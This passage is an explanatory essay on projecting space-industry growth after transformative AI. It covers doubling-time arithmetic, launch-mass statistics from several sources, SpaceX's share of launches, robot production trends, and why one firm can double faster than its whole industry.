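# Projecting how fast space industry could grow after transformative AI from today's production figures

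## How a doubling time turns today's output into a forecast

Projections of space industry after transformative AI estimate how long the industry would take to grow from a few thousand tonnes of spacecraft a year to the scale of planets. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) uses "transformative AI" to mean AI that lets machines replace workers so fully that adding machines is enough to make the economy grow. Forecasters typically take a present figure, such as the mass launched into orbit each year, assume a doubling time, and count the doublings needed to reach a target. A common target is a Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate solar collectors that orbit the Sun and capture much of its output.

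The projection starts from a baseline, which is today's measured output or stock. The doubling time is how long a quantory growing at a steady percentage rate takes to double. Economists often express the same information as a continuous annual growth rate, written λ. Dividing 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) by λ gives the doubling time in years. For example, one of the growth rates Damon Binder computed in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) is 0.61 a year, at which output doubles in 1.1 years. Because growth compounds within the year, output at that rate is about 84% larger after twelve months, so λ is a little different from the annual percentages in the news.

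The whole forecast then fits in one line:

T = d × log2(target ÷ start)

Here T is the number of years until the target is reached, d is the doubling time in years, and log2 of a number is how many times 1 must be doubled to reach it, so log2 of 8 is 3. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, so growing a thousandfold takes about ten doublings, whether from a thousand tonnes to a million or from a trillion to a quadrillion.

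### From today's launches to a Dyson swarm

The astronomer Jonathan McDowell counted 3,194 tonnes of payload launched worldwide in 2025, or about 3.2 × 10^6 kg (*Satellite statistics*, Jonathan's Space Pages). *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) proposes making the swarm's mirrors from half of Mercury, or 1.65 × 10^23 kg. That is about 5.2 × 10^16 times the mass launched in 2025, so reaching it would take log2(5.2 × 10^16) ≈ 55.5 doublings. If the annual mass doubled every year, it would reach the mass of the swarm in 55.5 years. It would take 278 years with a doubling time of five years, and less than five years with a doubling time of one month.

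That mass is nearly 3% of Earth's, so nobody expects it to leave Earth on rockets. The calculation uses launched mass as a proxy for the size of space industry and counts how many times that industry would have to double, wherever its factories are and whatever they mine. It also assumes a constant doubling time from the launches of 2025 to the last stages of work on Mercury. This is a very strong assumption, and a more careful forecast divides the growth into phases, gives each its own doubling time, and adds up the years.

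In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson used the same arithmetic in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* to argue that a civilisation could plausibly take apart a planet as large as Jupiter and surround its star with the pieces. He estimated that population and industry growing at 1% a year would expand by a factor of 10^12 in about 3,000 years. The formula gives a little under 2,800 years, since a factor of 10^12 is 39.9 doublings and each takes about 70 years at 1%. At the same rate, the 55.5 doublings from today's launches to half of Mercury would take almost 3,900 years. With a one-year doubling time, they would take 55.5 years, about one-seventieth as long.

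### Which errors matter

The baseline and the doubling time are both uncertain. In the formula, the doubling time multiplies a logarithm that contains the baseline. The table gives the years needed for annual output to reach 1.65 × 10^23 kg, using the measured baseline and baselines ten times smaller and larger.

| Doubling time | Start: 319 tonnes a year | Start: 3,194 tonnes a year | Start: 31,940 tonnes a year |
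|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 29 years | 28 years | 26 years |
| 1 year | 59 years | 56 years | 52 years |
| 2 years | 118 years | 111 years | 104 years |
| 5 years | 294 years | 278 years | 261 years |

A tenfold error in the baseline changes the projected time by log2 of 10, or 3.3 doublings, which is about 6% of the total. Overestimating the doubling time by a factor of two doubles the projected time. For an error in the baseline alone to have the same effect, the starting figure would have to be about 60 nanograms a year instead of 3,194 tonnes.

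Disagreements about launch statistics therefore hardly matter when projecting this much growth. BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches 2025 Year in Review* estimated that launch providers carried 2.7 million kg of spacecraft in 2025, about 15% less than McDowell's count. Starting from the lower figure adds about a quarter of a doubling, or three months if industry doubles every year. The choice of target also matters little, since using all of Mercury instead of half adds one doubling.

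Armstrong and Sandberg make a similar point about their plan for Mercury, arguing that the details are not very important once the machinery can feed its own growth. This is true of the size of the first installation, but not of the length of each cycle of mining and building, because doubling the cycle length roughly doubles the time to finish.

The baseline matters more when the target is close. Going from 3,194 tonnes a year to a million takes only 8.3 doublings, so a tenfold error in the starting figure changes the answer by 3.3 doublings, or 40%. Rough launch data is therefore good enough for forecasting a Dyson swarm but not for forecasting the next few decades of launches.

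### Flows and stocks

A flow is an amount per unit of time, such as tonnes launched per year. A stock is an amount that exists at a given moment, such as the number of factories or robots. The worked example mixed the two, since 3,194 tonnes a year is a flow and a finished swarm is a stock. After 55.5 doublings, a single year's output would equal the mass of the swarm, and the output of all earlier years would already have accumulated.

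Under steady growth, the accumulated total equals current annual output multiplied by the doubling time and divided by 0.693. With a one-year doubling time, the total is 1.44 years of output at the current rate, so the swarm would be complete after 55.0 doublings instead of 55.5. With a five-year doubling time, the total is 7.2 years of output, and completion would take 52.7 doublings, or 263 years instead of 278. The correction is small for the same reason that errors in the baseline have little effect on the forecast.

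A more serious mistake is to confuse what an industry makes with what it uses to make it. Satellites don't build more satellites, so the annual tonnage can keep doubling only if the stock that produces it (rocket factories, machine tools, power plants, and the people or robots who run them) keeps doubling too. To predict how the doubling time might change, forecasters therefore have to look at how quickly that stock can grow.

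### Why AI would change the doubling time

Production today needs workers as well as machines. If a factory with a hundred machines and a hundred workers buys another hundred machines but can't hire anyone, its output barely rises. Trammell and Korinek explain that capital accumulates with output but labour does not, so the scarcer of the two limits output. The number of workers depends instead on births, migration and schooling. Rich countries have kept growing by making each worker more productive, at roughly 2% a year, which means one doubling in about 35 years.

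Full automation would remove that brake, because the economy could manufacture its workers along with everything else. In the simplest case that Trammell and Korinek consider, machines can do anything that people do, and output is

Y = A × K + B × L

where K is the stock of machines, L is the number of human workers, B is what each worker produces, and A has a concrete meaning: how many machines a machine can build per year. If the economy reinvests a share s of what the machines make, and a fraction δ of them wears out each year, the stock of machines grows at

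λ = s × A − δ

As an invented example, suppose each machine can build 0.8 of a machine per year and 5% of machines wear out annually. If all output is reinvested, λ is 0.75 and the stock doubles in eleven months. If half is reinvested, λ is 0.35 and doubling takes two years. If a fifth is reinvested, doubling takes more than six years. The equation doesn't include the number of human workers, and growth no longer needs new inventions. If inventors do raise A, each doubling takes less time than the last.

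The same equation helps explain why machines multiply so slowly now. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and that most investment replaces worn-out equipment. Building more factories makes little sense without workers to staff them, so s is low today partly because labour is scarce. Automation would give owners a reason to raise s.

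An industrial explosion is very fast growth of physical production once automated factories and robots can build more of themselves. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), which they describe as a rough research note, divides it into three stages. The first is AI-directed human labour, in which AI systems coach manual workers through cameras and microphones and run firms better, while office workers who have lost their jobs move into physical work. Together these changes might raise physical output about tenfold, once. The second is autonomous robot factories, in which robots take over the physical work and a whole network of factories, more plausibly than any single robot, becomes able to build copies of itself. The third is nanotechnology, in which very small machines do the building, and work faster because small objects take less time to make.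 In the formula, the first stage is a head start of 3.3 doublings. The other two shorten the doubling time, to roughly a year at first and perhaps to days or weeks in the end, so they affect long-range forecasts far more.

### Continuing a trend or computing a rate

A forecaster can choose the doubling time d by measuring how fast something has been doubling and continuing the trend, or by calculating how fast it could double given what production physically requires. The two methods can give very different results. According to Forethought, the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years, but it calculates a doubling time of about one year with present physical technology and plentiful AI labour. At those rates, 55.5 doublings would take 333 years or about 56 years.

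A trend already includes the effects of the permits, failed launches, strikes and nervous investors that slow industries down, so a forecaster doesn't have to list them. But it includes those effects only under the conditions in which people measured it. The six-year figure describes how many robots firms chose to buy while robots could do a limited range of jobs and factories needed human operators. Extending it past full automation assumes that the shortage of workers will keep limiting growth after the shortage has ended. Trammell and Korinek note that growth looks steady only over the last two centuries, and that global growth sped up sharply with the Industrial Revolution. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have missed that acceleration.

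The other approach starts from input-output tables, official statistics showing how much each industry buys from every other industry to make its product. With data on the equipment each industry uses, they can be used to calculate how quickly a fully automated economy could double. Binder gets a doubling time of roughly one year, against a few decades at present. This result depends mainly on the assumptions that automation is complete and that the economy reinvests everything it can. If it reinvests only half, the doubling time rises to 20 months, and the 55.5 doublings take 93 years instead of 56. Growth would also be slower at first. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder finds that energy output would take roughly four years to double the first time, because today's economy makes too few of the machines that make machines. A slow start like this adds a few years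 to the forecast but does not lengthen the later doublings.

Incomplete automation is a harder problem for computed rates. Binder replies that if humans still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short again. That is a large increase for an economy on Earth, but only 4.3 of the 55.5 doublings needed to reach a Dyson swarm. The reply therefore depends on engineers automating the last tasks in the meantime, as Binder expects. That seems likely enough, but it is a forecast about technology that input-output tables cannot support.

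Neither method covers the time needed to invent equipment that does not exist yet. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) objects to reading the dates of specific technologies off economic growth. It also regards comparisons with fast-breeding fruit flies, which Forethought uses for its upper limit, as weak evidence. It proposes that researchers define one technology concretely, state what the AI systems can do and how many there are, and then estimate how long development would take. For a Dyson swarm, that estimate would have to cover miners, launchers and collectors that work on Mercury, and the development time would be added to the time taken by the doublings.

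## Mass launched to orbit each year as the starting figure

McDowell's figure of 3,194 tonnes for 2025 is payload mass, which covers satellites, capsules and space-station cargo, including the fuel inside them. Payload mass is the best single measure of what the space industry delivers in a year, mainly because the alternatives are more misleading. Satellite counts don't account for size. The consultancy BryceTech counted 4,544 spacecraft in 2025, 58% more than in its review of 2024, but their total mass grew by only 25% because the average spacecraft shrank from 756 kg to 597 kg. Launch counts don't distinguish small rockets from large ones.

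Revenue can instead undercount satellites that companies build for themselves. Starlink, SpaceX's network of broadband satellites, made up 70% of the mass launched in 2025. But the European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) estimates in its *Report on the Space Economy* that Starlink accounted for only 4% of the value of spacecraft manufacturing, because SpaceX builds the satellites itself instead of buying them on a market.

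### The yearly series

The table gives four counts of payload mass, in tonnes. Advanced Television's *Study: Private satellite launches exceed government* reported the ESA column's figures for 2022 and earlier, which come from Eurospace, the European industry association that supplies ESA's data. The Space Foundation, an American nonprofit, published its 2022 estimate in The Space Report's *Per Nation Mass Share of an Estimated 973,000 KG, 2022*. SatNews' *The latest Space Foundation's Space Report now available* (2025) gives the foundation's 2024 figure and a growth rate that implies the 2023 figure.

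| Year | Jonathan's Space Pages | BryceTech | ESA and Eurospace | Space Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2021, yearly average | – | – | 498 | – |
| 2022 | – | – | just under 1,000 | 973 |
| 2023 | – | – | – | about 1,360 |
| 2024 | 2,539 | 2,171 | about 2,080 | 1,900 |
| 2025 | 3,194 | 2,712 | 2,730 | – |
| 2026, part of year | 2,121 (to late September) | 1,380 (to end of June) | – | – |

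All four counts show steep growth up to 2025, but growth slowed sharply in 2026. According to BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches* (2026), rockets carried 6% more mass in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, but 2% less in the second quarter. BryceTech regards this as ordinary fluctuation. McDowell's count looks weaker still. If the last quarter of 2026 makes up the same share of the year's mass as the last quarter of 2025 did in BryceTech's figures, his total will be just under 3,000 tonnes, 6 or 7% below the record.

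The counts disagree partly because operators do not publish the mass of every satellite. BryceTech fills the gaps with estimates and later revises them. For example, it gave 616 tonnes in its briefing for the third quarter of 2025, then raised the figure to 640. For 2024, the highest count in the table is a third above the lowest, a difference of 0.4 doublings.

### What the counts leave out

Choices about what to count can change the total more than these disagreements do. A rocket's upper stage, which pushes the payload to its final speed, usually reaches orbit too, but *Jonathan's Space Pages* and BryceTech leave out its mass. *On the Anthropogenic and Natural Injection of Matter into Earth's Atmosphere* (2020) estimates that upper stages typically add 0.24 tonnes for each tonne of payload, which would raise the 2025 total from 3,194 tonnes to about 3,960.

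Counting rockets' capacity instead of their actual payload inflates the figure more. SpaceX flew its Falcon 9 rocket 165 times in 2025, carrying an average of 13.5 tonnes. A Falcon 9 can lift 22.8 tonnes to a low orbit if SpaceX does not recover the booster, the large first stage that it normally lands and reuses. Counting every flight at that capacity would add more than 1,500 tonnes to BryceTech's world total, an increase of 57%. Failed launches make little difference, since 315 of the year's 324 launches succeeded by ESA's count.

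The Space Shuttle distorts the older figures. McDowell counts the orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew, as payload, so each flight added about a hundred tonnes that returned to Earth a week or two later. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) gives 16,200 tonnes of payload for 1990 to 2010, 65% of which returned with the Shuttle. That averages about 770 tonnes a year with the returned mass and 270 without it. The mass launched in 2025 was four times the first average and twelve times the second, so a forecaster's estimate of past growth depends on which one they use.

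### Doubling times from different windows

A fitted doubling time depends heavily on the years chosen for the fit.

| Window | Change in yearly mass | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the space age to 2025 | inferred from the all-time total | 9.5 years |
| 2010 to 2019 | roughly level at 500 tonnes | none |
| 2019 to 2025 | about 500 to 2,730 tonnes | 2.5 years |
| 2022 to 2025 | about 1,000 to 2,730 tonnes | 2.1 years |
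| 2024 to 2025 | 2,171 to 2,712 tonnes | 3.1 years |
| First half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | 1,296 to 1,380 tonnes | 11 years |
| 2021 to 2025, without Starlink | 465 to 824 tonnes | 4.8 years |

The doubling time of yearly launch mass over the whole space age can be estimated from the total launched, assuming steady growth. By the end of 2025 the world had launched 43,669 tonnes, according to *Jonathan's Space Pages*, or 13.7 times that year's output. Multiplying 13.7 by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, gives a doubling time of 9.5 years. Subtracting the mass that returned with the Shuttle between 1990 and 2010 lowers it to 7.2 years. A cruder method, which guesses that rockets carried 20 tonnes in 1960, gives a similar 8.9 years. Halving that guess gives 7.8 years, and doubling it gives 10.3.

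Growth was never steady, though. ESA puts the average over the past two decades at about 500 tonnes a year excluding Starlink, and Eurospace found almost the same average for the ten years to 2021. A curve fitted in 2019 would have shown no growth, or even a decline if the data included the Shuttle, which last flew in 2011. SpaceX began launching Starlink satellites in bulk in 2019, and the total grew more than fivefold by 2025. The table uses the ten-year average for 2019. Starting from 400 or 600 tonnes instead would change the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 from 2.5 years to 2.2 or 2.7.

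*Astronomy, Doughnuts, and Carrying Capacity* (2023) found the same dependence in the number of working satellites. That number doubled every 1.2 years at the start of the space age, every 16.7 years during the long middle period, and every 1.7 years recently. Without Starlink, the recent doubling time is 5.0 years, counting from about 2015. The mass launched outside Starlink was level for much of that time, so other operators were launching more but smaller satellites.

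Short windows of data capture the latest acceleration in launches, but they also give unusual years more influence. *Narrow-Shell Stochasticity in Source-Sink Models of the Low Earth Orbit Environment* (2026), which models space debris, projects launch numbers to 2125. It fits a flexible statistical curve to the three most recent years, predicts the next year, adds the prediction to the data and repeats. Anything peculiar to 2023, 2024 and 2025, when one company was filling one constellation, can therefore influence a century of predictions.

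Going from the mass launched each year today to half the mass of Mercury requires 55.5 doublings. That would take 117 years at a doubling time of 2.1 years, or 527 years at 9.5 years. Even the shortest doubling time in the table is about twice the one year that Binder calculates for a fully automated economy.

### More launches and heavier loads

Mass to orbit can grow because rockets fly more often or because each one carries more. Between 2022 and 2025, launches rose 74% in ESA's count, from 186 to 324 a year, while the average load rose 57%, from 5.4 tonnes to 8.4. Both rose because SpaceX added flights that carried much more than the average rocket.

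BryceTech's figures show 25% more launches in 2025 than in 2024, but the average load stayed at about 8.4 tonnes, so the growth in mass came from more launches rather than heavier loads. When most of the mass travels on one type of rocket that already flies nearly full, only more flights or a bigger rocket can raise the total.

More flights need more launch pads, or less time between launches at each pad. ESA describes launch-site operations as a critical bottleneck, although the shortest gap between two launches from the same site fell from almost five days in 2010 to 3.5 hours in 2025. The number of launches has grown slowly over the long term. *Guided Self Replicating Factory* counts 1,231 in the 1970s, or 123 a year, so the 2025 record is only 2.6 times the annual average of half a century earlier.

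The bigger rocket is SpaceX's Starship, designed to carry at least 100 tonnes and to be fully reusable. The Space Review reports from SpaceX's prospectus that Falcon rockets cannot deploy the company's next-generation V3 broadband satellites, whereas one Starship can carry 60. Starship released V3 satellites in flight in September 2026, and one of them photographed the ship (Boucher, 2026, *SpaceX Q3 2026*). This supports the view in AIAA's *SpaceX and China Power Record-Breaking Year for Orbital Launches* (2026) that future growth may depend on different factors from those behind the recent surge.

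### Extrapolations to 2040

The next table applies three of the fitted rates to McDowell's 2025 figure of 3,194 tonnes, with the rate without Starlink rounded to five years. Starting from ESA's count would lower every entry by 15%.

| Doubling time | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 years (whole space age) | 4,600 tonnes | 6,600 tonnes | 9,500 tonnes |
| 5 years (recent growth without Starlink) | 6,400 tonnes | 12,800 tonnes | 25,600 tonnes |
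| 2.5 years (2019 to 2025) | 12,800 tonnes | 51,000 tonnes | 204,000 tonnes |

By 2040, the fastest projection reaches 21 times the tonnage of the slowest. The two projections describe very different industries, and each industry would need customers for its tonnage and rockets to carry it.

Launching 9,500 tonnes in 2040 would mean that operators replace worn-out satellites and moderately enlarge their constellations. About 700 Falcon 9 flights a year could carry this mass, so the projection does not depend on Starship succeeding. The projection is also close to what market analysts expect. Ex Terra JSC's *Nearly 17K Small Satellites Forecast to Launch Through 2035* reports a forecast by the consultancy Novaspace in which satellites under 500 kg average 254 tonnes a year and make up 6% of all launched mass. This implies a total of about 4,200 tonnes a year. If launched mass grew from ESA's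 2,730 tonnes and doubled every 9.5 years, it would average almost exactly that much from 2026 to 2035.

The middle projection assumes that Starlink grows as fast as everything else. That growth is not assured, because a constellation that stops growing needs only replacement satellites. Fortune (2026) gives about 9,600 Starlink satellites in orbit at the end of March 2026. If each lasts five years and weighs 600 kg, the average for those launched in 2025, replacing them takes about 1,150 tonnes a year. SpaceX launched about 1,900 tonnes of Starlinks in 2025, so only maintaining the network would cut that mass by about two-fifths. Heavier V3 satellites and rival networks would offset some of that drop. Broadband constellations, including Amazon's and two Chinese ones, already accounted for 79% of the small satellites launched in 2025, according to BryceTech's *Smallsats by the Numbers* (2026).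 Carrying 25,600 tonnes a year would take about 1,900 Falcon 9 flights or 256 Starship flights, so this projection practically requires Starship or a similar rocket.

The fastest projection requires demand beyond broadband, and the main candidate is the orbital data centre, a satellite that carries AI chips and runs them on solar power. ESA reports that SpaceX applied to the US Federal Communications Commission in 2026 for up to one million of these satellites and plans to start deploying them as early as 2028. If each satellite weighed one tonne and lasted five years, keeping a million in orbit would take 200,000 tonnes of launches a year, almost exactly the projection for 2040. Starship would have to carry 100 tonnes to orbit more than five times a day. Launch would also have to become much cheaper, as Terzi and Nicoli expect in *From Sputnik to starship* (2026).

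An application to a regulator is weak evidence of demand, because it costs little compared with building the satellites. *On the Anthropogenic and Natural Injection of Matter into Earth's Atmosphere* counted proposals for nearly 110,000 constellation satellites in 2020, but at the end of 2025 fewer than 15,000 satellites of all kinds were working in orbit. There is demand for computing power itself. Boucher reports that SpaceX's AI business took in more money than Starlink in the third quarter of 2026, and ESA notes that the AI company Anthropic has rented one of SpaceX's data centres in Tennessee and expressed interest in orbital ones. But customers will choose orbital data centres only if they cost less or can be built faster than those on the ground. The fastest projection therefore depends on that comparison as well as on Starship.

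### Why reuse separates launching from manufacturing

Mass to orbit measures how much cargo rockets carry, but projecting industrial growth requires knowing how much hardware factories make. Reusing rockets lets the cargo increase without a matching increase in production.

A simplified Falcon 9 example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the booster weighs 25 tonnes empty and the upper stage 4 tonnes. If SpaceX threw both away after every flight, the 165 flights of 2025 would have used up 4,785 tonnes of rocket. If each booster flew 25 times and only the upper stage was thrown away after every flight, each flight would use up an average of 5 tonnes, or 825 tonnes for the year. SpaceX also launched 2,225 tonnes of payload, so the total hardware needed would be 3,050 tonnes with reuse and 7,010 without it. A company could therefore switch from disposable to reusable boosters and launch 2.3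 times as much without making any more hardware. A forecaster who used launched tonnage to measure production would count this as 1.2 doublings, even though the industry's output had not changed.

The Shuttle is an extreme case, because its flights between 1990 and 2010 added roughly 10,500 tonnes of mass that returned to Earth to the launch statistics, while NASA built just one orbiter in those years. Starship could have a similar effect on a larger scale. SpaceX had not recovered an upper stage when it published its prospectus in May 2026. If it learns to reuse both stages quickly, a fixed fleet could multiply the mass reaching orbit by flying more often. Some of those flights would carry only propellant to refuel other ships, which adds tonnage but no machinery.

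Almost all satellites, by contrast, fly only once, so a tonne of new satellites in orbit means that factories built a tonne of satellites, apart from the fuel. Satellites dominated the payload in 2025, so mass to orbit that year is a reasonable measure of spacecraft production but a poor one of rocket production. Mass to orbit plus the upper stages, which nearly all operators still discard, comes to about 3,960 tonnes, not counting the boosters that operators of other rockets threw away.

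The industry's growth looks much slower when measured in money than in mass launched. ESA values the world's spacecraft manufacturing and launch services at €60 billion in 2022 and €75 billion in 2025, a doubling time of 9.3 years, while the mass launched doubled every 2.1 years. The gap is partly due to cheaper hardware and partly due to the low value this accounting gives to satellites SpaceX builds for itself. The factories that make the rockets and satellites probably grew at a rate between the two.

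## Why one firm can double faster than its whole industry

Leading firms sometimes double their output every year or two, and output of a new product can double in months. Applying such a doubling time to a whole industry will usually give a growth forecast that is too fast, because the rest of the industry grows more slowly.

An industry's growth over a year is the average of its firms' growth rates, each weighted by the firm's share of output at the start of the year. If one firm has 20% of the output and doubles every year while its competitors don't grow, the industry grows by 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 0% = 20% in the first year. The table continues the example, with the industry's initial output set to 1.0.

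| Year | Leading firm | Everyone else | Total | Firm's share | Industry growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 80% | 80% |

The firm doubles every year, while the industry takes 2.6 years to double for the first time. Its second doubling takes 1.4 years and its third 1.2, because the firm makes up more of the total each time. The firm and the rest of the industry each grow at a constant rate throughout, so the industry can never grow faster than the firm's 100% a year. A forecaster who had only the totals might miss this and expect production to keep speeding up.

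### SpaceX and everyone else

SpaceX began the decade with a similar share. In 2020 it made 26 of the world's 107 orbital launch attempts, or 24%, according to the SpaceNews article *SpaceX, China drive new record for orbital launches in 2025*. In 2025 it made 165 of 324. Over those five years, SpaceX's launches doubled every 1.9 years, while everyone else's doubled every 5.1 years and the world total doubled every 3.1 years. At SpaceX's rate, the 55.5 doublings to a Dyson swarm would take roughly 105 years, and at the world's rate about 175.

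SpaceX dominates even more by mass. It reports in its amended prospectus, the *S-1/A* (2026), that it has launched over 80% of all mass sent to orbit each year since 2023. The next table compares its growth with everyone else's, using mass figures from BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches 2024 Year in Review* and the 2025 edition.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass launched by SpaceX | 1,860 tonnes | 2,225 tonnes | 20% |
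| Mass launched by everyone else | 312 tonnes | 487 tonnes | 56% |
| World mass | 2,171 tonnes | 2,712 tonnes | 25% |
| Starlink satellites | 1,982 | about 3,170 | 60% |
| All other spacecraft | 891 | about 1,375 | 54% |

The other launch companies grew almost three times as fast as SpaceX, but they started with only 14% of the mass. They therefore contributed 8 percentage points of the world's 25% growth, and SpaceX contributed 17. SpaceX's own figures put its growth at 30% instead of 20%, mainly because they give a lower mass for 2024. They also show its growth slowing from 40% in 2024 to 30% in 2025 and 24% in the first quarter of 2026.

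SpaceX's growth looks faster when measured by satellites launched than by mass launched. The law firm Milbank's *Space Business Review* (2024) lists 1,982 Starlinks launched in 2024 and 7,632 in total. Aviation Week's *SpaceOps* (2026) puts the total at 10,801 by 25 December 2025, which implies about 3,170 satellites launched in 2025 if both totals include those that have since burned up. At that rate of growth, SpaceX's annual satellite output doubles every 1.5 years, while the mass it launches, which includes other customers' payloads, doubles every 3.9 years by BryceTech's count.

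Once one firm has most of the output, the industry's growth rate stays close to that firm's. BryceTech estimated that SpaceX launched 491 tonnes in the second quarter of 2026, 12% below its quarterly average for 2025. Everyone else launched 241 tonnes, twice their 2025 average, but the world total was 8% above its average. A single quarter is a noisy measure, but the same arithmetic applies over longer periods. If SpaceX had stopped growing at the end of 2025, the other companies would have needed to launch 6.6 times their 2025 tonnage in 2026 to double the world total.

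A dominant firm also has little room to grow by gaining market share. A firm with 20% of a market can grow fivefold, or 2.3 doublings, by taking over the rest. SpaceX could have added only 22% to its 2025 tonnage by carrying every other company's payloads.

### New robots and old ones

The robot industry has an even wider range of growth rates. In a report for Epoch AI, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated how many robots of five kinds the world produced in 2025 and how fast each kind grew between 2022 and 2025. Humanoids are shaped roughly like people, quadrupeds walk on four legs, and most wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. The last column gives what they consider achievable or plausible by the end of 2030 if demand jumps at the end of 2027.

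| Kind of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time | Possible yearly output at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–10 million |
| Quadrupeds | about 81,000 | 10 months | 2–15 million |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 98 months | – |
| Wheeled robots | about 33 million | 42 months | – |
| Drones | about 16 million | 33 months | 100–500 million |

Humanoid production is quadrupling each year, but humanoids were only 0.03% of the robots made in 2025, so another quadrupling would add only about 0.1% to the total number produced. Excluding drones and wheeled robots, arms, the oldest product, make up 85% of output. Arms, humanoids and quadrupeds together grow by about 30% a year, a doubling time of 2.6 years. This count treats all robots as equal. Weighting by price would probably give the slow-growing arms even more influence, because an entry-level quadruped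 costs only about $1,600.

Denain and Rivière consider the humanoid trend unreliable because it starts from so few units and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. They have more confidence in the trend for quadrupeds, which customers use for inspection and security.

The estimate of humanoid robot output in 2030 assumes that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work, making demand nearly unlimited. It is based on how wars changed production. During the Second World War, growth in American fighter-plane output rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold a year, and growth in Soviet tank output rose from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold. In the most comparable cases, the yearly multiplier rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Applying this increase to humanoid production for three years gives 10 to 30 million robots a year by the end of 2030.

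Denain and Rivière then checked whether factories and suppliers could keep up. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere, so manufacturers would spend much of 2028 preparing to produce. Parts would also run short. With these limits, they consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible if suppliers expand aggressively. They start from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027. Growing from there to the clearly achievable range means doubling every 9 to 12 months, slower than the current trend even though customers would buy every robot.

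These estimates assume that people still run the factories, and they leave out robots that build other robots. The wartime cases are also limited as evidence about whole economies. Tank production grew so quickly partly because governments converted car factories, but an economy cannot make more of everything by converting factories from one product to another.

The stock of working robots grows much more slowly than humanoid output. Its most recent doubling took six years, as Forethought noted. Five million robots now work in factories, according to the industry association IFR (2026). Adding 570,000 arms a year increases that stock by about 11%. At a steady 11%, the stock would take a little over six years to double even if no robots wore out. The 16,000 humanoids made in 2025 would add 0.3% if they all went to work in factories.

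### Growth that depends on the rest of the economy

A low starting point makes fast growth easier because each early doubling needs few resources. Doubling humanoid output from its 2025 level takes 16,000 more robots a year, whereas doubling the stock of factory robots takes another five million. The advantage shrinks with every doubling, and a large economy does not have it.

A firm can also grow by taking customers from its competitors, which adds nothing to the industry's output. A new product can likewise grow by replacing an older one. If electric cars go from 5% to 10% of annual car production while total production stays level, electric-car output doubles but the car industry does not grow. The new product can also use much of the same plant. Denain and Rivière report that Ford converted a plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. Solar-panel makers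 similarly benefit from larger industries that already produce glass, aluminium and electricity. Most of SpaceX's growth, by contrast, added to the industry's output. It grew mainly by launching its own satellites, and other companies' launches nearly doubled between 2020 and 2025.

It probably matters more that a fast-growing firm's suppliers have spare capacity, or other customers the firm can outbid. The world makes about seven billion cameras a year, so a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. A humanoid needs 20 to 40. Denain and Rivière calculate that all the suitable reducers now made would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

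That is 31 times the output of 2025, or five doublings, which would take two and a half years at the current pace. After that, humanoid makers could grow only as fast as reducer makers, unless they found a design that used fewer reducers. In the report's baseline scenario, reducer output doubles between 2028 and 2030. The doubling time for humanoids would then rise from six months to two years, even if humanoid makers could expand much faster. A surge in demand would make reducer makers expand sooner, and according to the report, their output could plausibly grow 10- to 30-fold in that case. Reducer makers would still need more machine tools, steel and trained staff.

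A growing firm can also hire workers from other industries. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 workers to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Firms could hire that many people without much difficulty. The whole economy has no other industries to hire from, so doubling everything at once would require using part of its output to build machines for the extra work.

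Firms can also invest other people's savings. SpaceX spent $20.7 billion on capital investments in 2025, about three-fifths of it for its AI business, while its operations brought in $6.8 billion in cash. Financing, which includes borrowing and selling shares, brought in another $26.4 billion. The world economy has no outside investors, so it can invest only what it produces and does not consume.

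A whole economy can't grow by taking market share, hiring from other industries or raising outside money, as a single firm can. Suppliers' spare capacity helps only until it runs out. Better designs and production methods keep their value, because the whole economy can use them. A firm's fast growth is still evidence that its own part of production, such as assembling satellites or humanoids, can expand quickly, but it is only weak evidence that the mines, steelworks, chip factories and toolmakers that supply the firm can do the same.

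A firm that buys its machines and metal has not shown that it can reproduce itself. SpaceX makes more of its own hardware than most companies do, but it warns investors in its prospectus that it depends on outside suppliers for specialised materials and components, some of which have only one source. Its plans for more frequent Starship launches also require much more steel and propellant.

Suppose a rocket company buys 0.1% of the machine tools made each year and doubles its purchases every year, while toolmakers double their output every ten years. After about eleven years the company would be buying every machine tool made, and its purchases could then double only once a decade. Long before that point, its orders would have begun to leave other industries, including its own suppliers, short of machine tools.

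The effect on a long forecast is large. If space industry could use other industries' spare capacity to complete its first five doublings in six months each, and the remaining 50.5 doublings took a year each, its annual output would reach half the mass of Mercury in 53 years. If every doubling took six months, it would reach that level in 28 years.

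## How launch and satellite costs fall with experience

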